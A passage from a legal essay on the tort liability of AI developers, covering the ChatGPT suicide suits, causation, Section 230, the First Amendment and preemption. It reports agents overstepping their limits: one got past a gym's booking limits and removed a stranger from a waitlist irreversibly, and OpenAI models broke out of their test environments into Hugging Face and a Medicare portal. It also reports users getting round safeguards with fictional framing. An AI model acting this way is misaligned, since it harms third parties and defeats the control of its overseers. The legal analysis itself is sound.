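These limits make little sense for a hosted chatbot, because the developer can warn every user at their next login and replace the model overnight without users having to return anything. Users also regularly receive new versions, so a court could treat each update as a new sale and judge it by what the developer knew on that date. A developer that learned in March that its model reinforced delusions would then have trouble defending the version it was still supplying in June.

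Withdrawing a model can cause harm, because some users rely on it for work and others have become attached to it. Reasonable care might call for the developer to give notice or withdraw the model gradually. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take back the copies others have downloaded, and may be able to do little more than publish a warning and a safer version.

Developers may worry that plaintiffs will use each improvement as evidence against them. The federal rule against using later repairs to prove negligence now also covers product defects. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post describing safeguards it hoped to improve. Under *Ault*, such changes may be admissible in the California cases as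 evidence about the earlier design.

### *Raine* and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, claiming defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. They also brought claims for wrongful death and unfair competition.

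The parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide, and that OpenAI's systems repeatedly flagged his messages but no one intervened. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If the parents prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that an alternative design with this safeguard was impractical, although recognising a person in danger may be more difficult than recognising a request for song lyrics.

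OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also said he had got around its safeguards, for example by pretending to be developing a fictional character, and had broken its terms of use by discussing self-harm.

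The argument about terms of use is the weakest of these. A manufacturer has to design for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore the terms or invent a cover story. The hundred referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they show that the safeguards worked at least some of the time. But the parents can reply that a product that detected the danger a hundred times should have done more than repeat the referral.

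In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with eleven other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, who can manage the exchange of evidence and avoid inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported it, while the Raines and the bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams opposed it. Murphy's order also paused all challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. Five of the eight cases in the original petition were about deaths, including those of two minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

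Judge Ethan Schulman, who now has the cases, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expect to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His case will test the line between design and ideas more severely than *Garcia* did, because the family's complaint is largely about the philosophy in those conversations.

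The plaintiffs have prepared for the possibility that Schulman will call ChatGPT a service. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so the negligence claims can continue if the strict liability claims fail.

The court does not appear to have set a trial date or decided whether ChatGPT is a product. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. A federal court could decide some of the same questions first. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths, because the state cases would not resolve all its claims.

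### The social media verdicts

No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot's design is defective, but juries have heard comparable claims about social media. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found social media companies liable for harm to young users.

The California case is the closer comparison. A young woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood said that features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback had addicted her and damaged her mental health. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was responsible for 70 per cent of the total. New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law for misleading the public about children's safety, and the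 jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties.

The Los Angeles trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. The $6 million award is trivial for Meta and Google, but a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reported in August that lawyers were preparing the second and third trials out of thousands of lawsuits.

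Neither verdict settles whether software is a product. The Los Angeles judge had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023 and let the negligence claims continue, so the jury decided whether the companies had been careless in their design and warnings. This is encouraging for AI plaintiffs in one respect, because they could lose the argument that software is a product and still win a case about design.

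Meta also faced a federal case in which several states accused it of deliberately making its products addictive. The judge mostly denied both sides' requests for summary judgment and scheduled an August trial before an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound her (Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). Meta settled with state attorneys general that month. The settlement may have encouraged further litigation. In October eight states sued OpenAI, and Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the states' claims resemble the ones Meta had just resolved.

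Chatbots differ from social media in ways that could help either side. A jury can consider endless scrolling separately from the videos a teenager watches, but it can't separate a chatbot's flattery from its words, so a developer can more easily call the claim an attack on ideas. However, Meta and YouTube could argue that other people made most of what their users saw, and OpenAI can't argue that about ChatGPT's replies.

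## Tracing a harm back to the developer

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot was defective, or that its developer was careless, can still lose because she must also prove that the fault caused her injury. She must establish both factual cause, which concerns whether the injury would have happened anyway, and proximate cause, which limits liability for remote consequences.

### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

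In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a doctor sent a sick night watchman home without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The doctor had been careless, but the widow's claim failed because the hospital could not have given her husband the antidote in time.

Someone suing an AI developer has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had taken the missing precaution, which means imagining a safer chatbot rather than no chatbot. OpenAI's statement that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT is relevant but not decisive, since a vulnerable person might still have survived with a safer product.

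Statistics can help, though less than plaintiffs might hope. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 heavy users of a careful version would have a psychotic episode in a given year, and that 5 in 10,000 users of the flawed version do. The flaw then accounts for two episodes in every five, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 40 per cent. If R is the risk with the flaw divided by the risk without it, the probability of causation is

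(R − 1) / R

which passes one half only if the flaw more than doubles the risk. A plaintiff with nothing but these figures would lose. She could do better with her own transcripts, for example if they showed that the chatbot introduced the delusion and she had at first resisted it.

### Decisions that come between the model and the injury

Under section 29 of the Restatement on physical harm, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. A hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun and it breaks her toe.

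Developers usually argue that someone else's decision came between the model and the injury. Lawyers call such a decision a superseding cause if it relieves the defendant of liability. It generally doesn't relieve the defendant if the risk of such a decision is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

Courts once treated suicide as a superseding cause almost automatically, and many still start from that position. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that someone who negligently injures another person is liable for a later suicide only if the injury left the victim unable to control the impulse. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the death. Hospitals that have taken charge of a suicidal patient can't rely on the older rule, because they were supposed to guard against that death. The Raines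 can argue that similar reasoning applies to OpenAI because it built safeguards for suicidal users. OpenAI can respond with *Nally*, where the court declined to treat pastors like hospitals.

Courts used to hold that a defendant was not liable for harm someone else deliberately caused by committing a crime. In 1910 Kentucky's highest court held that a railway that had spilled petrol was liable if a bystander lit it by accident, but not if he lit it on purpose. Most modern courts would ask whether the crime was foreseeable. The gunman's decision to attack in *Joshi* would therefore not protect OpenAI if a jury found that a careful company would have designed ChatGPT not to help plan an attack. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if he had hidden his purpose and received only facts he could have found in a library, partly because the attack would then probably have happened anyway.

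When a user deliberately gets around a safeguard, the developer's responsibility depends largely on how easy that was. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers stole chemicals that a school had not secured, and a younger boy found them and was badly burned. New York's highest court held that the theft didn't relieve the school of liability, since theft was the reason to lock the chemicals up. A safeguard that fails whenever a user says he is writing a novel is like an unlocked storeroom. If an expert needed weeks to defeat a safeguard, the developer has a good argument that it took reasonable care.

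States disagree about whether a manufacturer is liable when a business customer alters its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, despite evidence that it knew what its customer was doing. New Jersey's Supreme Court was more willing to hold a manufacturer liable for foreseeable alterations in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984). If a deployer switches off a model's self-harm filter, the developer may therefore avoid liability for the design in New York but not in New Jersey. Even in New York, the developer might have to warn deployers against switching it off, because in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) the court allowed a failure-to-warn claim over a meat grinder whose guard a supermarket had removed.

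AI agents make foreseeability harder to apply, since the user and the developer may both be unable to predict the steps an agent will take. Yao discusses Anat Lior's suggestion that courts should ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. He accepts that this helps establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't help a court divide the blame among several parties.

### Proof when nobody can see inside the model

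Even if nobody can explain why a model produced a particular sentence, a jury can usually see from the log what the user asked, how the model replied and, with an agent, which tools it used and in what order. Yao would make this log the main evidence because it lets a court find the point at which the agent left its assigned task. But the reasoning a model writes down may not accurately describe what produced its answer, and the company being sued often holds the only copy of the log.

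Experts can also rerun the conversation. If the version on sale gives the dangerous reply in 60 of 100 attempts, and a version with the missing safeguard added gives it in 3, that is good evidence of factual cause. The test is possible only if the developer has kept the old model, so plaintiffs have reason to demand early that the developer preserve it.

Scholars disagree about how serious the problem is. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) criticises the widespread assumption that ordinary ideas of causation fail when models are opaque and unpredictable. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate, and would replace the inquiry into causation with strict liability or no-fault compensation. This argument is more persuasive for a chatbot and a user who have shaped each other's messages for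 months than for an agent that leaves a record of each action.

Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool dealer's window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong, and the court held that he didn't have to, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. The doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", allows a jury to infer negligence when negligence usually causes that kind of accident and the defendant is the likely culprit.

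Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in an interview with Axios. If one runs a red light, she said, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without examining the underlying data.

The inference of carelessness works for the car because everyone knows what it should do at a red light, and one company usually controls how it drives. It is weaker for a chatbot that states the wrong dose of a medicine, because carefully built models make factual mistakes too. It is also weak when one company trained the model, another wrote the software that turns it into an agent and a user chose its permissions, since a court can't tell from the accident which of them was careless. European courts will have a broader power under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They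 will be able to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

### The fitness class

An Australian whom the press calls Andrew used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as a personal assistant, to get a place in a fitness class. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he reportedly ran it on Anthropic's Claude, though nobody has said which version. The agent got around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. Andrew then asked if it could move him up a waiting list. It removed the person in first place, told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third, and couldn't undo the change when he asked. Some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, but the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber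 security agency, treated it as a useful warning. ASD (2026) described the risk as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant.

Several parties could share the fault. Andrew gave the agent access without requiring it to ask before acting. The booking software reportedly never checked whether a customer was entitled to cancel someone else's place. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the latest models from leading developers usually refuse to do this sort of thing. A plaintiff could use his statement to argue that a safer model was feasible.

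A computer crime is harder to prove. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access or modify restricted data, but the accused must intend to do so and know that he has no authority. Andrew had already seen the agent get past one limit when he made his second request. That is some evidence that he should have been more careful, but not that he intended to cancel a stranger's place. The agent can't supply the missing intent because, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains, only a person or an entity the law recognises, such as a company, can have legally relevant intent.

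### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from the company's own test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face spotted an autonomous agent in its systems, according to SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*. OpenAI had built the model and was running the test, and nobody outside the company had asked for the intrusion, so it can't blame a deployer or a user. A negligence claim would examine how well OpenAI had isolated the test, what it knew about the model's hacking skills, and how quickly anyone noticed. Meta reported in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing, after a configuration error gave it internet access. A court could assess that error as an ordinary human mistake, without any theory of machine autonomy.

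The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A company has intent only through its people, and no public evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff wanted the model to enter Hugging Face. If employees had watched an agent attack an outside company and let it continue, prosecutors would have a much better case. The Act also lets victims sue for some losses, but not over negligent software design, so Hugging Face would need to bring that claim under tort law. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

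In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, in June. The agent had reached ["public and non-public files"](iTnews)

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*, though Albanese said he believed no personal information was involved (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). If OpenAI was running this agent itself, the questions about fault and intent are the same as for Hugging Face. Albanese also complained that OpenAI disclosed the breach too late, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A decision to delay would be easier to judge than the breach,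 because people would have made it.

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, concludes that the law has no clear answer. This is true of how much each party would owe, but there is little doubt that the liable party must be a person or a company.

### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, part of California's Civil Code since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

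The best-known attempt at such an argument came from Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested to a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), on the bill of that name, said that nobody appeared to have tried the defence in California and that it would probably fail.

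TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would stop defendants from arguing about foreseeability and user error, and would come close to imposing strict liability. The committee disagreed, and the state Senate later added a clause to settle the point. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

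Because of that clause, the law has a fairly small effect. OpenAI couldn't tell a California jury that the model acted by itself and that the company is therefore not responsible. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the model did, which is often the same argument. According to an earlier legislative analysis, the bill would have stopped defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text doesn't.

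### Employee or tool

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's careless acts at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts treated AI agents as employees, a victim wouldn't have to show that the company was careless in choosing or supervising the agent.

But the comparison also gives the company a possible defense. Employers generally aren't liable for harm an employee causes while on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". Andrew could argue that cancelling a stranger's place was a frolic. Yao accepts part of the comparison for agents that stray from their task, but he pairs it with strict product liability, so the developer may have to pay when the user does not.

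The law currently treats an AI agent as a tool. The American Law Institute's Restatement on agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. *Agentic AI*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, takes a similar view and advises organisations to assume that they will be liable for what their agents do. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting outside the job. That defence isn't available for a tool, but the victim normally has to prove that someone was careless or that the tool was defective.

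Neither approach leads directly to the developer. The employer in the comparison is whoever gave the agent its task, usually a user or a deployer, and the developer is more like the school that trained the employee. The comparison also assumes that the agent works for only one party. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives a counterexample, a shopping agent that its developer has secretly set up to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that the main remaining gaps concern the liability of model developers.

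### Dividing the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest example of how a jury divides blame between a person and an automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

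Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he wasn't watching the road. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

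After this verdict, an AI developer can expect little protection from a user's carelessness, at least where that carelessness was predictable. The case also shows the value of logs, because an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find.

The amount a developer owes for the same share of fault varies by state. Suppose a jury awards $4 million for medical bills and lost earnings and $6 million for pain and suffering, and finds the developer 20 per cent at fault and a bankrupt deployer 80 per cent. In a Florida negligence case, the developer would pay $2 million. In California, each defendant can owe all of the financial losses but only its own share of the rest, so the developer would pay $5.2 million.

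A criminal's share of the fault can matter even more. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault for an assault outside a bar to the attacker and 20 per cent to the bar, and the appeal court let that division reduce what the bar owed. OpenAI could ask for the same treatment in the Tumbler Ridge cases. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which concerned a man shot in a Wal-Mart car park, Florida's Supreme Court refused to let careless defendants reduce their share by blaming the gunman. A 2023 statute changed that rule for property owners, but it doesn't obviously help a chatbot company, so Joshi may be able to recover more from OpenAI than a plaintiff with a similar case in California.

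### Contracts that pass the cost on

Developers try to settle some questions of liability in advance through their terms. These commonly limit what a customer can claim, and may require a business customer to indemnify the developer, or reimburse it, if someone sues over the customer's product.

A customer's indemnity doesn't stop the victim from suing the developer, because the victim never agreed to it. It only shifts the loss to the customer, and only as far as the customer can pay. If a start-up with $1 million promises to cover a $10 million judgment, the developer still bears most of the loss.

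Clauses that limit liability can bind customers, but not always. Under the product liability Restatement, a seller can't use a disclaimer to defeat a consumer's claim for physical injury from a new product. California also refuses to enforce terms that excuse a company from liability for its own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. So these clauses are most useful to developers when a business customer has lost only money.

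### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone with modest skill can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can foresee this, which would expose it to liability under New Jersey's approach to altered machines, but it would have a strong defence under New York's. A plaintiff's best claim would probably concern what the developer did before release, such as whether it tested how dangerous the model would be with its safeguards removed.

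The plaintiff also has to show which model the attacker used. Courts have a few times relaxed the requirement to prove who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him, and California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman injured by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market. A court could easily refuse to extend either case to open-weight models. Some of their developers may have been careful, unlike the two hunters, and the models differ in their abilities and safeguards, while the drug was the same whoever made it.

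If the plaintiff can identify the model, its developer may argue that the attacker would have used another one. Courts don't usually excuse a defendant who caused an injury just because someone else was ready to cause it. The argument is stronger when the plaintiff complains about a missing safeguard, since the developer can say that a refusal would have delayed the attacker by only a few minutes.

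Some open-weight models run on the servers of a cloud provider, which may be able to see misuse and stop it. Lior told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. When a criminal runs the model on his own computer, there is no hosting company to share responsibility.

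## Laws that can cancel or cap liability

A plaintiff can have good evidence of duty, fault and causation and still recover little or nothing, because another law blocks her claim or a contract limits it. AI developers could seek such protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the First Amendment, federal preemption and their own terms of service. Some also want legislatures to create new protections.

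### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the reason Facebook generally isn't liable when one of its users defames somebody. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applies it when three conditions hold:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
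3. The information was "provided by another information content provider."

An online chatbot easily meets the first condition, and most of the argument is about the third. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) quotes the definition of an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore lose the protection without being the sole author.

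The argument for covering chatbots is that their output depends on other people's words, both the user's prompt and the text the model learned from. This is most persuasive when a user has worked hard to get a forbidden answer. The lawyer Jess Miers told the magazine Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. But a court could find the company not liable under the ordinary rules on negligence and causation, without deciding that the user wrote the answer.

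The argument against applying Section 230 to chatbot output is that the model writes the sentences. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered a flat-sharing site that made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. It held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles, but was not responsible for what users wrote in an open comments box. A chatbot that writes a whole paragraph contributes far more than the site's questionnaire did. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it doesn't cover chatbot output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*.

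Two rulings that federal judge Richard Seeborg issued on the same day in March 2026 show how much Section 230 protection depends on who created the content. Both suits concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, and Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithm had spread the advertisements, and he dismissed the case. Seeborg is also hearing the federal suit against OpenAI over two deaths, so his reasoning in *Bouck* may soon matter for ChatGPT.

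The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, when Seeborg held that a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes this as a familiar pattern, in which the argument that gets plaintiffs past Section 230 defeats the rest of their case.

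Jonathan Blavin, who defended Character Technologies in *Garcia*, and a colleague write that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case when AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content (Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026)). Developers seem to have noticed, since OpenAI chose not to invoke Section 230 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case in which ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law, arguing that nobody could reasonably have taken the output as a statement of fact (Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). The *Garcia* ruling didn't address Section 230 either.

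A German court has faced a similar question under different law. Techdirt reported in July that a Munich court had ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they drew connections that did not appear in any of the linked sources.

Section 230 could still protect an AI company for material that its users wrote. For example, X hosts users' posts and runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to them. Section 230 gives X a good defence for a user's false post but a poor one for a false reply by Grok. The statute is largely irrelevant when an AI agent empties someone's bank account, because the victim's complaint isn't about published material.

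### *Lemmon v. Snap* and claims about design

A plaintiff can also avoid Section 230 through its second condition, by suing the company as a designer rather than as a publisher. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on photos and videos, and many users allegedly believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. Two teenagers and a 20-year-old drove faster than that and died in a crash shortly after one of them had opened the filter. The parents sued Snap for negligent design. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without monitoring or changing anything its users posted.

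Calling a claim a "design" claim isn't enough to avoid Section 230. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court rejected design claims by a plaintiff who, at 15, was assaulted by adults he met through the dating app, because the claims would have required Grindr to police what its users communicated. To apply the two cases, it helps to ask what the company would have had to change. Snap could have removed its filter without changing any messages.

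Most design claims against chatbots should pass this test, because a developer can add an age check or reduce flattery without changing anything a third party wrote. Even if a court thought such a claim was about publishing, the developer would still have to show that someone else provided the chatbot's words.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened the protection further by holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Meta and TikTok therefore could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss cases against them, and more than 3,000 suits could go ahead. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal was the statute's main benefit, because a website facing years of legal costs will delete lawful posts to avoid them. That is a serious concern for a small forum, but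 a weaker reason to dismiss a case about a feature the company built itself, since deleting users' posts wouldn't fix the feature.

### Songs, films and games

The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as criminal laws, because a court that orders damages for speech is using government power to punish it. For decades, American courts have relied on the amendment to reject claims that a song, film or game led someone to violence or suicide.

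In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over songs their son had listened to. A California appeal court rejected the claim, holding that the First Amendment protected the songs unless Osbourne had intended them to cause an imminent suicide and they were likely to do so. A Louisiana court applied similar reasoning to the film *Natural Born Killers* in *Byers v. Edmondson* (2002), and the court in *Wilson* gave the First Amendment as another reason to reject the claim over *Mortal Kombat*. Artists can't know which listeners are in danger, and they would avoid dark subjects if they had to pay whenever a listener came to harm.

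But the protection has limits. In *Weirum*, the radio station argued that its contest was protected speech. California's Supreme Court replied that the First Amendment doesn't allow the infliction of physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act." In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. Patients and clients can also sue doctors and lawyers for careless advice.

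Like the song, a chatbot's reply may contain a story or an opinion that would be protected in a novel. But Osbourne knew nothing about the young man who was listening, whereas a chatbot, like a doctor, responds to one person's situation and may have had months of information about how he is coping.

### What the *Garcia* court decided about speech

Character Technologies relied on the media cases in its motion to dismiss. It also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote, whoever or whatever the speaker was. In May 2025 Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she found that it had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. She said the company could not rely on the protection given to video games without showing how its chatbot resembled them. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy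 Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to a language model. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage.

Many reports, such as Maruccia's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected*, misreported this as a ruling that chatbots have no free speech protection. The Associated Press story was more careful, reporting that Conway had rejected the free speech arguments "at least for now" (The Star's *US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* (2025)). She left the question open, and the company could have raised it again with better arguments or more evidence.

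Conway may have added to the confusion by writing in a footnote that the chatbot is not a person and so has no constitutional rights. The dispute was about the rights of the company and its users, and no defence depended on the chatbot having rights.

Critics thought even leaving the question open was a mistake. The free speech group FIRE supported the company's unsuccessful request for an immediate appeal, arguing that people express themselves with AI as they do with any other tool (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling. The critics have a strong point, because if chatbot output had no First Amendment protection at all, a government could ban chatbots from criticising it.

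A court could hold that a language model's output is protected speech and still allow claims about careless personal advice or a missing age check. That seems better than denying that the output is speech, because it keeps political discussion protected without giving a company immunity for everything its product writes.

No appeals court appears to have decided the First Amendment question since *Garcia* settled. The next ruling may come in *Joshi*, the Florida State University case, where the widow argues that the First Amendment can't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360).

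Developers will find it awkward to combine a Section 230 defence with a claim that the chatbot's words are their own protected speech, because Section 230 requires them to argue that someone else provided those words. Character Technologies avoided the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive the output, and other developers will probably do the same.

### The executive order on state AI laws

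In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directs his administration to list state laws it considers harmful so that the Attorney General can challenge them in court, and it threatens to withhold broadband funding from states that keep them (Cheddar).

The order can't cancel a tort suit. Under the Constitution, federal statutes take priority over conflicting state law, and so do regulations that agencies issue with authority from Congress. A president can use an executive order to direct federal officials, but not to repeal a state's negligence law. Like any other challenger, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), by the lawyer Lena Kempe, also argues that the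 order doesn't excuse companies from liability.

It could still affect some lawsuits indirectly. The government could challenge a statute such as California's AB 316, which stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense, or a state could repeal such a law to keep its broadband money. The general duty of care would still apply in either case. The Justice Department could also file its views in a private case, but the judge wouldn't have to accept them.

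### What Congress could preempt

Congress could block these suits, but whether a preemption statute did so would depend heavily on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal boating statute barred states from having their own "law or regulation" on boat equipment. The Supreme Court held that a widower could still sue the maker of a motor without a propeller guard, because those words didn't cover judge-made tort law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a federal medical device statute barred state "requirements" that differed from federal ones. The Court held that "requirements" did cover tort duties, so a patient injured by a burst catheter lost his claims.

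In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI, so most tort suits would probably survive, though developers would argue otherwise. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

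The White House's recommendations to Congress in March 2026 could reach further, because they would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This could end suits like those over Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University if "penalising" includes awarding damages, but not if it covers only fines.

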